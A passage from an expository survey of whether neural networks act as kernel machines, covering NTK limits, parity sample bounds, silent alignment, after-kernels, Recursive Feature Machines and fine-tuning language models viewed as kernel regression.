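| 1,024 hidden units | 42.6% | 55.7% |
| Infinite width, with feature learning | 43.3% | 56.5% |

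The zero comes from theory. In the NTK limit, the lists are as random after training as before, so each answer is effectively a random pick from 71,288 words from text8. This is a hard test for a fixed kernel because it uses the hidden layer and ignores the output, which is the part a fixed kernel can train. It confirms that the hidden layer learns nothing in that limit, but it doesn't rule out that a kernel method could answer analogies in some other way.

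Their other experiment was fairer in this respect because it kept the final layer. It used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. The network was given one example each of five characters and had to classify new examples of them, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. It had been trained on many small tasks of this kind to find starting parameters from which a few gradient steps would be enough. The fixed-kernel limit of a linear network reached 41.7% accuracy, while a linear network with only eight hidden units reached 64.5%. The feature-learning limit was more accurate still, and the networks came closer to it as they widened. That limit also beat the kernel limits of a ReLU network, so on this task learning features helped more than nonlinearity did.

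Both experiments had to use linear networks because the computation needed to calculate the feature-learning limit of a nonlinear network grows exponentially with the number of training steps. Using linear networks helps isolate the effect of features, since all the linear models in the comparison can represent only linear functions of the pixels. But we can conclude little from the results about deep nonlinear networks.

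### Parity, a task that fixed kernels learn slowly

Sparse parity is the standard task on which theorists prove the advantage of learned features. Each input is a list of $d$ bits, written as $+1$ or $-1$. The label is the product of $k$ of these bits, and the learner is not given their positions. With $k = 2$, the label is $+1$ if the two relevant bits agree and $-1$ if they differ.

A fixed kernel needs on the order of $d^k$ examples to get a low squared error. The proof is short:

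1. A kernel machine trained on $n$ examples outputs a weighted sum of the $n$ functions $K(\cdot, x_1), \dots, K(\cdot, x_n)$. These functions depend on the kernel and the training inputs, but not on the labels.
2. There are $N = \binom{d}{k}$ possible rules, one for each choice of $k$ bits. Any two of them are uncorrelated over all inputs, because the product of two different parities is another parity, which averages to zero. The rules therefore behave like $N$ perpendicular arrows of length 1.
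3. The $n$ functions span a space of at most $n$ dimensions. If we project $N$ perpendicular unit arrows onto such a space, the squared lengths of the projections add up to at most $n$.
4. Averaged over the possible rules, the kernel machine can therefore capture at most a share $n/N$ of the label, so its average squared error is at least
$$1 - \frac{n}{N}.$$

The constant $b$ doesn't help, since constants are perpendicular to every parity. Always answering zero already gives an error of 1. For 100 bits, the bound is as follows.

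| Relevant bits | Possible rules | Examples needed to halve the error, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 | 2,475 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 80,850 |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 1,960,613 |

A kernel designed for the two relevant bits would do much better on that rule but correspondingly worse on others. The bound holds for any kernel chosen before the labels are known, including the NTK. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) stresses that no amount of extra width or training time overcomes it.

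The examples contain enough information to identify the right pair of bits. With 100 bits and $k = 2$, a wrong pair has a one-in-a-million chance of agreeing with 20 random examples, so a search through all 4,950 pairs would almost certainly find the right one. The kernel machine fails because the functions it uses are spread evenly over all the pairs and can't be concentrated on one.

A network can concentrate them. Four ReLU units are enough for two relevant bits, because

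$$x_1 x_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big( |x_1 + x_2| - |x_1 - x_2| \big), \qquad |z| = \max(0, z) + \max(0, -z).$$

The difficulty is finding which weights to keep, and the gradient gives some indication. Suppose a network's output starts at zero, and one of its hidden units, $\max(0, w \cdot x)$, has equal positive weights on all the bits and a positive outgoing weight. The first gradient descent step changes weight $i$ in proportion to the average of the label times $x_i$ over all inputs, counting inputs that don't activate the unit as zero.

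For the relevant bit $x_1$, the label times $x_1$ is $x_2$, because $x_1^2 = 1$. On inputs that activate the unit, $x_2$ is a little more likely to be $+1$ than $-1$, since the unit adds it to the sum. For an irrelevant bit $x_3$, the product is $x_1 x_2 x_3$, which averages almost to zero. With 101 bits, the averages are 0.0398 for the two relevant weights and $-0.0004$ for the rest, so training enlarges the relevant weights about 99 times as fast as it shrinks the others. The unit comes to respond mainly to the two relevant bits, and the tangent kernel then treats inputs as similar when they agree on those bits.

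The relevant average is about $0.4/\sqrt{d}$, and with $n$ examples its random error is about $0.7/\sqrt{n}$. To distinguish the relevant weights from the irrelevant ones, $n$ therefore has to grow roughly in proportion to $d$ (with a logarithmic factor, because a larger $d$ means more irrelevant weights that could look relevant by chance). With 10,000 bits, fewer than a million examples are enough to put the two relevant weights five standard errors above zero, whereas a fixed kernel needs at least 25 million to halve the error.

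This agrees with the known results for two bits. *Feature selection with gradient descent on two-layer networks in low-rotation regimes* (2022) reports that any kernel needs about $d^2/\epsilon$ examples to reach a test error of $\epsilon$, while ReLU networks outside the NTK regime need $d/\epsilon$. Guarantees for realistic training are harder to prove. For standard SGD, the paper proves only a sample size of $d^2/\epsilon$, no better than a kernel, and its results that surpass the NTK require gradient flow and exponentially wide networks.

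The hint gets weaker as the number of relevant bits, $k$, grows. The label times a relevant bit is a product of $k - 1$ bits, whose average over active inputs shrinks as $d^{-(k-1)/2}$, so by the same reasoning the network needs about $d^{k-1}$ examples. This is a factor of $d$ fewer than the kernel needs, but still enormous for large $k$. *Pareto Frontiers* describes very narrow networks that learn parities by this mechanism and need about $d^k$ examples, as many as a kernel, so a network that can learn features doesn't necessarily need less data.

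*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) treats parity as a case where feature learning is essential. Other tasks have the same structure. According to *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2023), a kernel needs about $d^k$ examples to learn any polynomial of degree $k$ in $d$ variables, even one that depends on only a few directions. A three-layer network can first learn a quadratic feature of the input and then a function of that feature, using about $d^2$ examples, up to logarithmic factors.

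*A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (2026) lists proofs of such separations for parities and for functions that depend on only a few directions of normally distributed inputs, and presents a separation that doesn't depend on how the inputs are distributed. *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (2026) reports an exponential gap between kernels and networks on parity but none on smooth functions, so the advantage isn't universal. Tasks involving natural images and text may resemble either case, so whether learning features helps with them has to be measured.

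### The gap on images

Fixed kernels have done clearly worse than trained networks on images. *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (2022) cites an earlier comparison on CIFAR-10 in which the kernel predictor had more than 20% lower test accuracy than a deep network. This gap doesn't measure the value of features alone, because the deep network had the best regularisation (methods that discourage overfitting) then available. The lazy networks of Chizat and colleagues also did much worse on these images, partly because their training was unfinished. Both comparisons are old and use small photographs. Pleiss and Cunningham describe the results up to 2021 as mixed, with infinite-width models doing better than finite networks in some settings and worse on more complex tasks.

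Pleiss and Cunningham wanted to isolate the effect of width. In ordinary networks, extra units also let the network represent more functions, which can hide any harm from width. They therefore studied deep Gaussian processes, layered models in which every unit is a random function flexible enough to approximate anything, so extra units don't expand what the model can represent. They proved that such a model still turns into a single-layer Gaussian process with a fixed kernel as it gets wider.

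They illustrated the loss with data that jump from one level to another at zero. A model one unit wide fitted the jump because it had learned a similarity that reached far on either side of zero but only a short way near zero. In the infinitely wide model, similarity depended only on the distance between two inputs, so the model couldn't fit the jump. The best width for these models was often 1 or 2.

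Ordinary networks trained with a penalty on squared weights showed a milder version of the effect. On CIFAR-10, sufficiently deep ones did best with about 500 hidden units per layer and worse with more. Without the penalty, the pattern didn't always hold. Yang and Hu's word lists, however, kept improving with width. The two results are compatible because Yang and Hu chose a scaling that lets networks keep learning features as they widen, whereas the models of Pleiss and Cunningham approach a fixed kernel.

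### Whether weak optimisers explain the gap

Sernau (2024), in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, argues that the absence of feature learning is not enough to explain why the NTK does poorly. An infinitely wide layer with random weights already contains every possible unit. When training moves these units, it changes the output by making some kinds of unit more common and others rarer. The final layer can have the same effect by giving more weight to the kinds that would have become more common. Sernau proves that, for any change to the inner units of such a network, some change to the final weights gives the same outputs, provided that the random weights cover all possible values with a smooth density. He adds that gradient descent on the final layer stops only where no such change would lower the loss.

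This is a good argument about what an infinite network can represent and how well it can fit its training data, but it doesn't show that the network will predict as well on new data. Many settings of the final weights fit the same examples, and with frozen units gradient descent finds the one whose function has the smallest norm under a fixed kernel. The parity bound therefore applies to this network too. The network contains the four units that compute $x_1 x_2$, but also the units for every other pair of bits, and training the final layer to distinguish them takes on the order of $d^2$ examples.

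Sernau's experiment raises a different problem for the usual explanation. He trained a six-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on web text for 40,000 steps. Each layer of a transformer contains a small fully connected network, and he compared four versions of it: the original, one of the same size with its first layer frozen, a standard NTK version, and an NTK version that imitates the optimiser Adam. The standard NTK version ended with a higher loss than the frozen one. Neither could learn features in these small networks, so feature learning can't explain the difference.

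The version that imitates Adam closely tracked the frozen network across a range of widths. It uses the same kernel as the standard version and differs only in the weight each training example receives. A better optimiser therefore removed the part of the gap unrelated to features. Sernau's theory implies that the rest, the difference between frozen and unfrozen networks, should vanish at infinite width, but he leaves that test to future work. His results are a reason to distrust comparisons between a kernel that uses plain gradient descent and a network that uses Adam.

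### In-context learning without learned features

Language models can often work out a new task from a few examples in their prompt, with no change to their parameters. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) shows that a fixed kernel can do a simple version of this in-context learning, even though the ability seems to depend on learned features.

In this setting, a task is a hidden list of $d$ numbers, $\beta$. A prompt contains $L$ inputs $x_i$ with their answers $y_i = \beta \cdot x_i$, plus some noise, followed by a new input $x_{L+1}$ whose answer the model must predict. The kernel machine treats the whole prompt as one input. The model is trained on a limited pool of tasks and tested on tasks outside that pool.

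The kernel machine succeeds because a simple formula solves the problem approximately:

$$\hat{y} \propto \Big( \sum_{i=1}^{L} y_i x_i \Big) \cdot x_{L+1}.$$

When the prompt contains many examples, the sum is approximately proportional to $\beta$, so its dot product with the new input is approximately proportional to the right answer. Each term multiplies three numbers from the prompt, so the formula is a polynomial of degree three. Kernels of the type that Turnbull and Simon consider learn low-degree polynomials before higher-degree ones. With little data, the kernel machine predicts from the average training task. With more data, it learns the degree-three formula and can handle new tasks. With still more, it picks up higher-degree terms that encode the particular tasks in the training pool, and its performance on new tasks gets worse again. In one experiment, a network with fixed random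 features learned to handle new tasks almost perfectly after training on only four tasks, which Turnbull and Simon chose to balance each other.

Turnbull and Simon then trained 12-layer transformers, which do learn features, on pools of 256 tasks. According to the theory, memorising a pool depends on statistics of its tasks beyond their average and spread. When they removed the first of these statistics that, in the theory, causes memorising, the transformer kept handling new tasks throughout training, while transformers trained on ordinary pools began to memorise. The theory of fixed kernels thus predicted something about networks that aren't fixed kernels. That doesn't mean the transformers used a fixed similarity, because networks that learn features also tend to learn simple patterns first.

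Turnbull and Simon grant that feature learning makes in-context learning more efficient. They estimate that a fixed kernel needs about $L^2 d^2 / 2$ training prompts to learn the degree-three formula. That is about 8,000 prompts for 16 examples of eight numbers each, and five billion for 1,000 examples of 100 numbers each. These figures are for linear tasks with normally distributed inputs, which are far simpler than those in ordinary text.

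## The view that training changes the kernel

Many researchers accept that networks both predict by similarity and learn features. On their view, feature learning is a change in the tangent kernel that makes inputs similar if they share whatever matters for the labels. The trained network then uses the new similarity much as an ordinary kernel machine would. If they are right, we can still apply the theory of kernel machines to trained networks, but only once we know which kernel training has produced.

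### The smallest example

We can see the kernel change in a model with two factors, $f(x) = a\,(w \cdot x)$, where $a$ is a number and $w$ a vector. Let the inputs have two coordinates and let the correct label be $4x_1$, so that $x_2$ is irrelevant. The derivative of the output with respect to $a$ is $w \cdot x$, and the derivative with respect to $w$ is $a x$. The tangent kernel is therefore

$$K(x, x') = a^2\, x \cdot x' + (w \cdot x)(w \cdot x').$$

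The $a^2$ term treats both coordinates alike, while the other term compares inputs only along the direction of $w$.

Any $a$ and $w$ with $a w = (4, 0)$ fit the labels. Which of them training reaches depends on the start, because gradient flow never changes the difference $a^2 - \|w\|^2$. (Both squares change at the same rate, minus twice the average of the residual times the output.) If both factors start tiny and equal in size, they end equal in size, at $a = 2$ and $w = (2, 0)$, or at the same values with both signs reversed. Either way the kernel becomes

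$$K(x, x') = 8 x_1 x_1' + 4 x_2 x_2',$$

so the useful direction counts double.

If training starts from $a = 100$ and $w = (0, 0)$ instead, $w_1$ grows only to 0.04, and $a$ hardly changes. The kernel between the input $(1, 0)$ and itself rises from 10,000 to about 10,000.003. This is lazy training, and it ends with the same function, $4x_1$.

The two kernels generalise differently from new data. Suppose kernel regression is given a single example of the same rule, the input $(1, 1)$ with label 4. With the lazy kernel it returns $2x_1 + 2x_2$, because the example favours neither coordinate. With the learned kernel it returns about $2.67x_1 + 1.33x_2$, which is closer to the true rule. If the model has a further factor, $f(x) = ab\,(w \cdot x)$, and is trained from a small balanced start, its learned kernel gives the useful direction three times the weight of the other, and regression returns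 $3x_1 + x_2$.

### Learning the similarity before the function

Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, found that a network whose kernel changes a great deal can still end up as a kernel machine in the strict sense, with weights that depend only on the training data. This can happen if the kernel takes its final shape before the network has learned much.

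The two-factor model shows how this can happen. Let $a$ start at 0.01 and $w$ at $(0, 0.01)$, so that $w$ points along the useless coordinate. The inputs have mean zero, and their two coordinates are uncorrelated, each with variance 1. Under gradient flow on half the mean squared error, the model changes as follows.

| Time | Learned coefficient of $x_1$ (target 4) | Kernel of (1, 0) with itself | Kernel of (0, 1) with itself | Ratio |
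|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.0015 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 7.9 | 3.9 | 2.0 |

By time 1, the kernel already gives the useful direction double weight, although the model has learned less than 2% of the coefficient. After that, the kernel grows more than fiftyfold without changing shape.

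While the kernel is tiny, the network's outputs barely change, so the kernel's shape at that stage has little effect on the final function. Later, only the kernel's overall size changes, which affects how fast the network trains but not the function it learns. That function is therefore the one kernel regression would give with the final kernel, apart from an error that shrinks as the starting weights get smaller. Atanasov and colleagues call this silent alignment, because the kernel aligns with the labels before the loss falls much.

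They measure alignment by

$$\frac{y^\top K y}{\|K\|\,\|y\|^2},$$

where $K$ is the table of similarities among the training inputs, $y$ is the list of labels, and $\|K\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The value is 1 if the similarity of two inputs is simply proportional to the product of their labels. In the two-factor model it rises from 0.45 to 0.89.

The derivation covers linear networks with small starting weights and whitened data, which is rescaled so that all directions vary equally. In that case, the change in the kernel does not affect the predictions, because regression with the kernel from any earlier point in training would give the same final function. Nonlinear networks provide a better test. In a two-layer ReLU network trained on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten zeros and ones, the alignment settled at around time 50, while the loss and the size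 of the kernel began to change only at around time 300. Regression with the final kernel reproduced the network's outputs on test images well, but regression with the starting kernel did not. A residual network trained with Adam on 100 whitened photographs gave similar results.

Without whitening, silent alignment gets weaker. The kernel then changes shape while the loss is falling, and the trained network departs from regression with its final kernel. The effect therefore shows that a network can be a kernel machine with a learned kernel, but it doesn't show that networks trained on ordinary data usually are.

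### Measurements in trained networks

In *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020), Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues measured how soon a useful kernel appears. They trained a 20-layer residual network for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. At various epochs they replaced the network with its linear approximation at that point and trained that instead, which fixes the kernel from then on. With the kernel from epoch 3 or 4, the test error was at most a third of the error with the starting kernel. With the kernel from somewhere between epochs 30 and 90, the test error matched that of the fully trained network.

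They also found that the kernel's rate of change dropped sharply in the first few epochs and then stayed constant above zero. Training schedules usually lower the learning rate late in training, which could by itself slow the kernel's change, but the same pattern appeared when they held the learning rate constant.

The linear approximation includes the network's current output, so a kernel from epoch 90 is used together with a function already trained for 90 epochs. *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022) removes this advantage by discarding the current output and fitting the kernel alone. The main task was to tell dogs from horses in small artificial images that resemble CIFAR photographs. The kernel's test error stayed nearly constant for the first 140 batches, about half an epoch, then fell along a straight line on logarithmic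 axes until the measurements ended at epoch 32.

A straight line on such a plot means that each time the training time is multiplied by a given factor, the error shrinks by the same factor. If the error halves between epochs 1 and 4, it halves again between epochs 4 and 16. On a plot with linear axes, the same curve seems to drop quickly and then level off. Vyas and colleagues therefore reject the idea of an early phase of fast change followed by a slow one, though they accept that their measurements are compatible with the earlier ones. On either interpretation, the kernel is still improving long after the first few epochs.

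In *Properties of the After Kernel*, Long (2021) introduced the term after-kernel for the tangent kernel at the end of training. To measure its quality, he took kernels from networks after 0 to 200 epochs and used them to train support vector machines to tell threes from eights, fives from sixes, and cats from dogs, averaging the results over ten runs. A few epochs made the kernel much more accurate for a fully connected network on the digits and a convolutional one on the animals. On digits, the convolutional network's kernel was already good before training. For much of training, the support vector machine made fewer errors than the network that supplied its kernel, though the network eventually caught up. Long concludes that the network learns the kernel first and the classifier afterwards.

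He also swapped the top left and bottom right quarters of each image to test what the kernels depended on. The swap leaves most local detail intact but disrupts the overall arrangement. In the convolutional networks, training made the original and altered images less similar under the kernel, so the kernel had come to depend more on that arrangement. Networks trained with larger learning rates had better kernels, even when he trained every network to the same low loss. This fits the theory of wide networks, in which a kernel stays fixed only if the learning rate is small.

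Training can concentrate the kernel in a small share of its eigenvalues and align it with the labels. In *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment*, Baratin, George and colleagues (2020) trained VGG19, a 19-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and regularly computed its kernel on 100 images. With ten outputs per image, the kernel is a table with 1,000 eigenvalues. Its effective rank is 1,000 if all the eigenvalues are equal and close to 1 if a single eigenvalue dominates. Early in training, the effective rank fell to less than a tenth of its starting value, and the 40 largest eigenvalues came to make up over 70% of the total. The kernel also became more aligned with the labels, and the alignment exceeded 0.5 for the parts of the kernel from some intermediate layers.

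Networks learn patterns with large kernel eigenvalues quickly, so a kernel that aligns with the labels speeds up learning of the pattern in those labels. This alignment seems to be stronger for real patterns than for noise. When Baratin and colleagues replaced many of the training labels with random ones, the kernel aligned more closely with the correct labels of test images than with the corrupted training labels. The kernel's effective rank began to rise again when the network started to overfit. In another experiment, they added 1,000 randomly labelled digits to 10,000 ordinary ones, and the alignment rose faster and further on the ordinary digits.

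Guo and colleagues show the same result visually. They computed the similarities among 100 images, ten from each class, for networks trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10. Before training, similarity had little to do with class. After training, it was high between images of the same class and close to zero between images of different classes.

They also tried a task in which the correct boundary is the ellipse $100x_1^2 + x_2^2 = 1$, so a step along $x_1$ matters as much as a step ten times as long along $x_2$. A support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, which treats both coordinates alike, matched the ellipse worse than one that used the trained network's gradients as features. The Gaussian kernel could have done better if it could learn how much to weight each coordinate.

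### A kernel machine that learns features

Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2024) built a kernel method that does this, the Recursive Feature Machine. It needs no neural network. Its central quantity is the average gradient outer product,

$$M = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(x_i)\, \nabla_x f(x_i)^\top.$$

The gradients here are taken with respect to the input, not the parameters. Each diagonal entry of $M$ is the average squared sensitivity of the prediction to one coordinate, and the other entries record which coordinates act together. The method starts by treating all coordinates alike and then repeats three steps:

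1. Fit the training data by kernel regression.
2. Compute $M$ from the fitted function.
3. Replace the squared distance in the kernel with $(x - x')^\top M (x - x')$ and fit again.

A small example shows the effect. Take the four inputs $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$, label each with its first coordinate, and use the kernel

$$K(x, x') = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[m_1 (x_1 - x_1')^2 + m_2 (x_2 - x_2')^2\right]\right).$$

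Both coordinates start with weight 0.1, and after each round we rescale the weights to add up to 0.2. The correct output at the distant query $(1, 5)$ is 1.

| Round | Weight $m_1$ | Weight $m_2$ | Prediction at (1, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.198 | 0.002 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.000001 | 1.00 |

At first the query seems unlike every training example, because its second coordinate is far from theirs. But the fitted function is ten times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$ at the training inputs, so $x_2$ has almost no effect on the next kernel.

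The loop doesn't always work this well. If both weights start at 1 and we rescale them to add up to 2, they never settle, and the larger weight goes to $x_1$ in some rounds and to $x_2$ in others. These weights make the kernel so narrow that the function is almost flat near each training input, where the method measures the gradients. The starting kernel must therefore be smooth enough for the gradients to be informative.

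Networks may learn features in a similar way. In the two-factor model, the gradient with respect to the input is $aw$, so $M = a^2 w w^\top$, which is proportional to $w w^\top$, the part of the tangent kernel that training reshapes. Radhakrishnan and colleagues propose that in trained networks generally, the matrix $W^\top W$ of a layer's weights similarly lines up with the average gradient outer product taken with respect to the layer's inputs. They also report strong results for the Recursive Feature Machine on tabular data.

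### Modular addition

Addition modulo $p$ is a harder test, because the useful features aren't single coordinates. The training set contains some of the $p^2$ pairs of numbers from 0 to $p - 1$, each with its sum after wrapping around at $p$, and the learner must predict the remaining sums. The input encodes each number as a list of $p$ entries, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so nothing in it indicates that 4 lies between 3 and 5.

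A fixed kernel needs a large part of the table, for much the same reason that it learns parity slowly. For each possible answer, the correct output is 1 in the cells with that sum and 0 elsewhere. If we subtract the average, $1/p$, we get a pattern that adds up to zero in every row and column. Such patterns form a space of $(p - 1)^2$ dimensions, and renaming the numbers in every possible way spreads the target evenly over all of them. A kernel machine with $n$ examples can reach at most $n$ dimensions, which don't depend on the labels. Averaged over the renamings, it therefore captures at most a share

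$$\frac{n}{(p - 1)^2}$$

of the variation in the labels. A kernel that treats all the numbers alike cannot tell one naming from another, so on average over random training sets the limit holds for ordinary modular addition too. With $p = 97$, capturing half of the variation takes at least 4,608 of the 9,409 cells.

The usual kernels do even worse. They treat two pairs as more similar if the pairs have the same number in the same position, but two different pairs like this always have different sums. For $p = 2$, suppose the similarity is 1 for identical pairs, 0.5 for pairs that match in one position and 0.3 for pairs that match in neither. Label even sums $+1$ and odd sums $-1$, and train on every cell except $1 + 1$. Kernel regression then predicts $-1.01$ for the missing cell, but the right answer is $+1$.

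A better similarity would place the numbers on a circle, like the hours on a clock. Let $\theta_a = 2\pi a / p$ be the angle of the number $a$, and choose $M$ so that two pairs $(a, b)$ and $(a', b')$ have

$$x^\top M x' = \cos\alpha + \cos\beta, \qquad \alpha = \theta_a - \theta_{a'}, \quad \beta = \theta_b - \theta_{b'}.$$

Squaring this gives a quadratic kernel, whose cross term is

$$2\cos\alpha\cos\beta = \cos(\alpha + \beta) + \cos(\alpha - \beta).$$

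The angle $\alpha + \beta$ is the difference between the two sums on the circle, including wrapping, so the kernel now compares sums. On a twelve-hour clock, $3 + 4$ and $9 + 10$ both give 7 but have no number in common. Their similarity is 4, as high as each pair's similarity to itself. Pairs with the same sum are not always similar, because the kernel also compares the difference between the two numbers in each pair, and $3 + 4$ and $0 + 7$ have similarity zero. But regression can now give each candidate answer $c$ a score proportional to $\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b - \theta_c)$, which is highest when $c$ is right. The kernel has only nine independent features however large $p$ is, so a fraction of the table can be enough to find their weights.

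Mallinar and colleagues (2024) showed that a Recursive Feature Machine can find such a matrix without having circular structure built in. Within each block of the matrix they found, the entry for two numbers depends only on their difference, as $\cos(\theta_a - \theta_{a'})$ does. Accuracy on unseen pairs stays low for several rounds and then rises. Training error does not predict this rise, because kernel regression fits the training pairs exactly in every round. Neural networks often show a similar delay, known as grokking, on this task. The result of Mallinar and colleagues shows that neither the delay nor the solution requires a neural network.

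### Predicting the final kernel

For networks trained with weight decay, a penalty on the size of the parameters, a short calculation connects the trained network to its after-kernel. Let the penalty be $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2$, where $w$ now stands for all the parameters. When training has come to rest, the gradient of the loss plus the penalty is zero, so

$$\lambda w = -\sum_i r_i\, \nabla_w f(x_i).$$

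We now take the dot product of both sides with the gradient at a query $x$. The right side becomes a sum of after-kernel values. In a ReLU network without biases and with $q$ layers of weights, scaling all the parameters by $c$ scales the output by $c^q$, and it follows that $\nabla_w f(x) \cdot w = q f(x)$. Hence

$$f(x) = \sum_i \left(-\frac{r_i}{\lambda q}\right) K(x, x_i).$$

The weights don't depend on the query and the kernel is valid, so the network is exactly a kernel machine. We can check this with the two-factor model, for which $q = 2$. Training it on the input $(1, 0)$ with label 4 and $\lambda = 1$ gives $a = w_1 = \sqrt{3}$ and an output of 3. The residual is $-1$, so the weight is 0.5. The kernel of the input with itself is 6, and multiplying it by the weight gives 3, which matches the network's output.

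This kind of solution, a kernel machine whose kernel has adapted to the data, is called an adaptive kernel predictor. The formula does not specify the kernel that training will produce. Predicting that kernel requires solving for it and the residuals together, because each affects the other.

In *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) sort theories of feature learning into two families. Dynamical theories, in which they include work by Lauditi and colleagues (2025), follow the network through training. Static theories, such as that of Rubin and colleagues (2025), describe the distribution of networks that results from long training with added noise, and treat feature learning as the kernel adapting to the data. Rubin and colleagues call their theory multi-scale because it connects accounts in which training only rescales the kernel with those in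 which training also changes the kernel's direction. They find that, for the average output of a linear network, changing the kernel's direction has the same effect as rescaling it, which agrees with the linear case of silent alignment.

Göring and colleagues' own theory is a simpler static one for two-layer networks. It replaces the other units' influence on each unit with an average, so that the units become independent draws from one shared distribution. This distribution and the average output determine each other, so the calculation alternates between them until they agree. At infinite width under the NTK scaling, the units keep their starting distribution, and the theory reduces to regression with a fixed kernel. At finite width, it predicts that the weights favour no direction until the amount of data passes a critical value, when they suddenly turn towards the target.

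Göring and colleagues compared this with networks of 512 ReLU units trained on sparse parity. The theory predicted roughly when feature learning would begin, but the networks then improved much faster than it predicted. They propose that units that happen to start slightly aligned with the target receive larger gradients and become more aligned. As these units improve the predictions, the residuals shrink, and so do the gradients of all the other units. Only a few units end up specialised, which an average over identical units can't represent. When they gave the weights on each input coordinate their own variance, determined by the data, the theory matched the networks' learning curves. In kernel terms, a larger variance makes a coordinate count for more in the similarity between inputs, much as the matrix $M$ does in a Recursive Feature Machine.

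LeJeune and Alemohammad (2023), in *An Adaptive Tangent Feature Perspective of Neural Networks*, study a linear model whose tangent features can be linearly transformed during training. They show that this is equivalent to training with a penalty that favours approximately low-rank solutions, which use only a few directions. This agrees with the drop in effective rank in VGG19.

### Whether a learned kernel explains success

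Critics object that an after-kernel describes a network's success without explaining it. The kernel comes from a network that has already seen the labels, and in his experiments Long then trained the support vector machine on the same images as the network. Any function can be written as a kernel machine if the kernel is built from that function. Explaining good predictions by a kernel that groups images by class may therefore just restate that the network has learned the classes.

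One reply is that the learned kernel also works on data that weren't used to produce it. Vyas and colleagues trained networks on $n$ images, extracted the after-kernels and fitted them to $n$ fresh images. The resulting classifiers were about as accurate as the networks. In VGG19, the kernel also aligned with the labels of test images. A kernel that had merely stored its training labels would have failed both tests. This answers the charge of triviality, but we now have to explain why the kernel generalises.

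Vyas and colleagues make the objection more precise by measuring how test error falls as the amount of data $n$ grows. In their experiments, the error was roughly proportional to $n^{-\beta}$, so a larger $\beta$ means that additional data help more.

| Model | Exponent | Fall in error with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 51% |
| NTK (infinite width) | 0.213 | 39% |
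| Starting tangent kernel | 0.185 | 35% |
| After-kernel from 16,000 images | 0.103 | 21% |
| After-kernel from 64,000 images | 0.097 | 20% |

An after-kernel trained on $n$ images and fitted to those same images matches the network. But if we keep that kernel and only add data, its error falls much more slowly than the network's. Much of the benefit of more data therefore comes from a better kernel, and the after-kernel trained on 64,000 images is indeed more accurate than the one trained on 16,000. In a related experiment, Vyas and colleagues always fitted the kernel to 500 images but varied the number of images used to train it. Its accuracy kept improving as that number rose from 500 to about a million.

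No single kernel therefore accounts for the network's performance at every amount of data. An explanation has to include the rule by which data improve the kernel, and defenders of the view try to supply one. In the two-factor model, the rule follows from the equations of training. The Recursive Feature Machine succeeds at modular addition with a kernel that it computes by an explicit procedure, taking nothing from a trained network. The theory of Göring and colleagues predicts learning curves for two-layer networks on parity. For a network such as VGG19, however, the only known way to obtain the after-kernel is to train the network.

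## Which examples language models treat as similar

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict words in a huge body of text, then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples of some task or behaviour. When fine-tuning starts, pretraining has already shaped the network's tangent kernel. We can measure this kernel before fine-tuning, so it might predict how the new training will affect the model's answers to other questions. That would be a fairer test of the kernel view than most tests on image networks, which used kernels from networks already trained on the task in question.

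### Hidden activations and the tangent kernel

People often summarise the tangent kernel informally by saying that a training step on one input shifts inputs with similar hidden activations in a similar way. For the last layer this is exactly right. A language model scores a candidate next word by $f(x) = v \cdot h(x)$, where $h(x)$ is the list of activations in the last hidden layer and $v$ is a list of weights for that word. The derivative of the score with respect to $v$ is $h(x)$, so the last layer contributes

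$$h(x) \cdot h(x')$$

to the tangent kernel.

Lower layers contribute too, and for them similar activations aren't enough. Let $a(x)$ be the activations that enter a layer and $\delta(x)$ the derivatives of the output with respect to the sums that the layer computes. The layer's gradient consists of every product of an entry of $\delta$ with an entry of $a$, a fact that Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, use to make their calculations affordable. The layer's share of the kernel is therefore

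$$\big(a(x) \cdot a(x')\big)\,\big(\delta(x) \cdot \delta(x')\big).$$

If the dot product of the activations is 0.9 and the dot product of the derivatives is $-0.5$, the layer contributes $-0.45$. A step that raises one output then lowers the other through this layer, even though the activations are similar.

A language model applies the same weights at every position in a text, so a layer's contribution to the similarity between two texts is a sum of such products over all pairs of positions, one from each text. Two long texts can therefore be similar because of a single pair of phrases.

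### Fine-tuning as kernel regression

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked whether regression with the pretrained kernel gives the same results as fine-tuning. They used RoBERTa-base, a model of about 125 million parameters that fills in missing words. They classified film reviews by adding "It was ___." to the end of each review and comparing the model's scores for "great" and "terrible" in the blank. For each of 14 tasks, they trained on 16 or 64 examples per class, with five random choices of examples.

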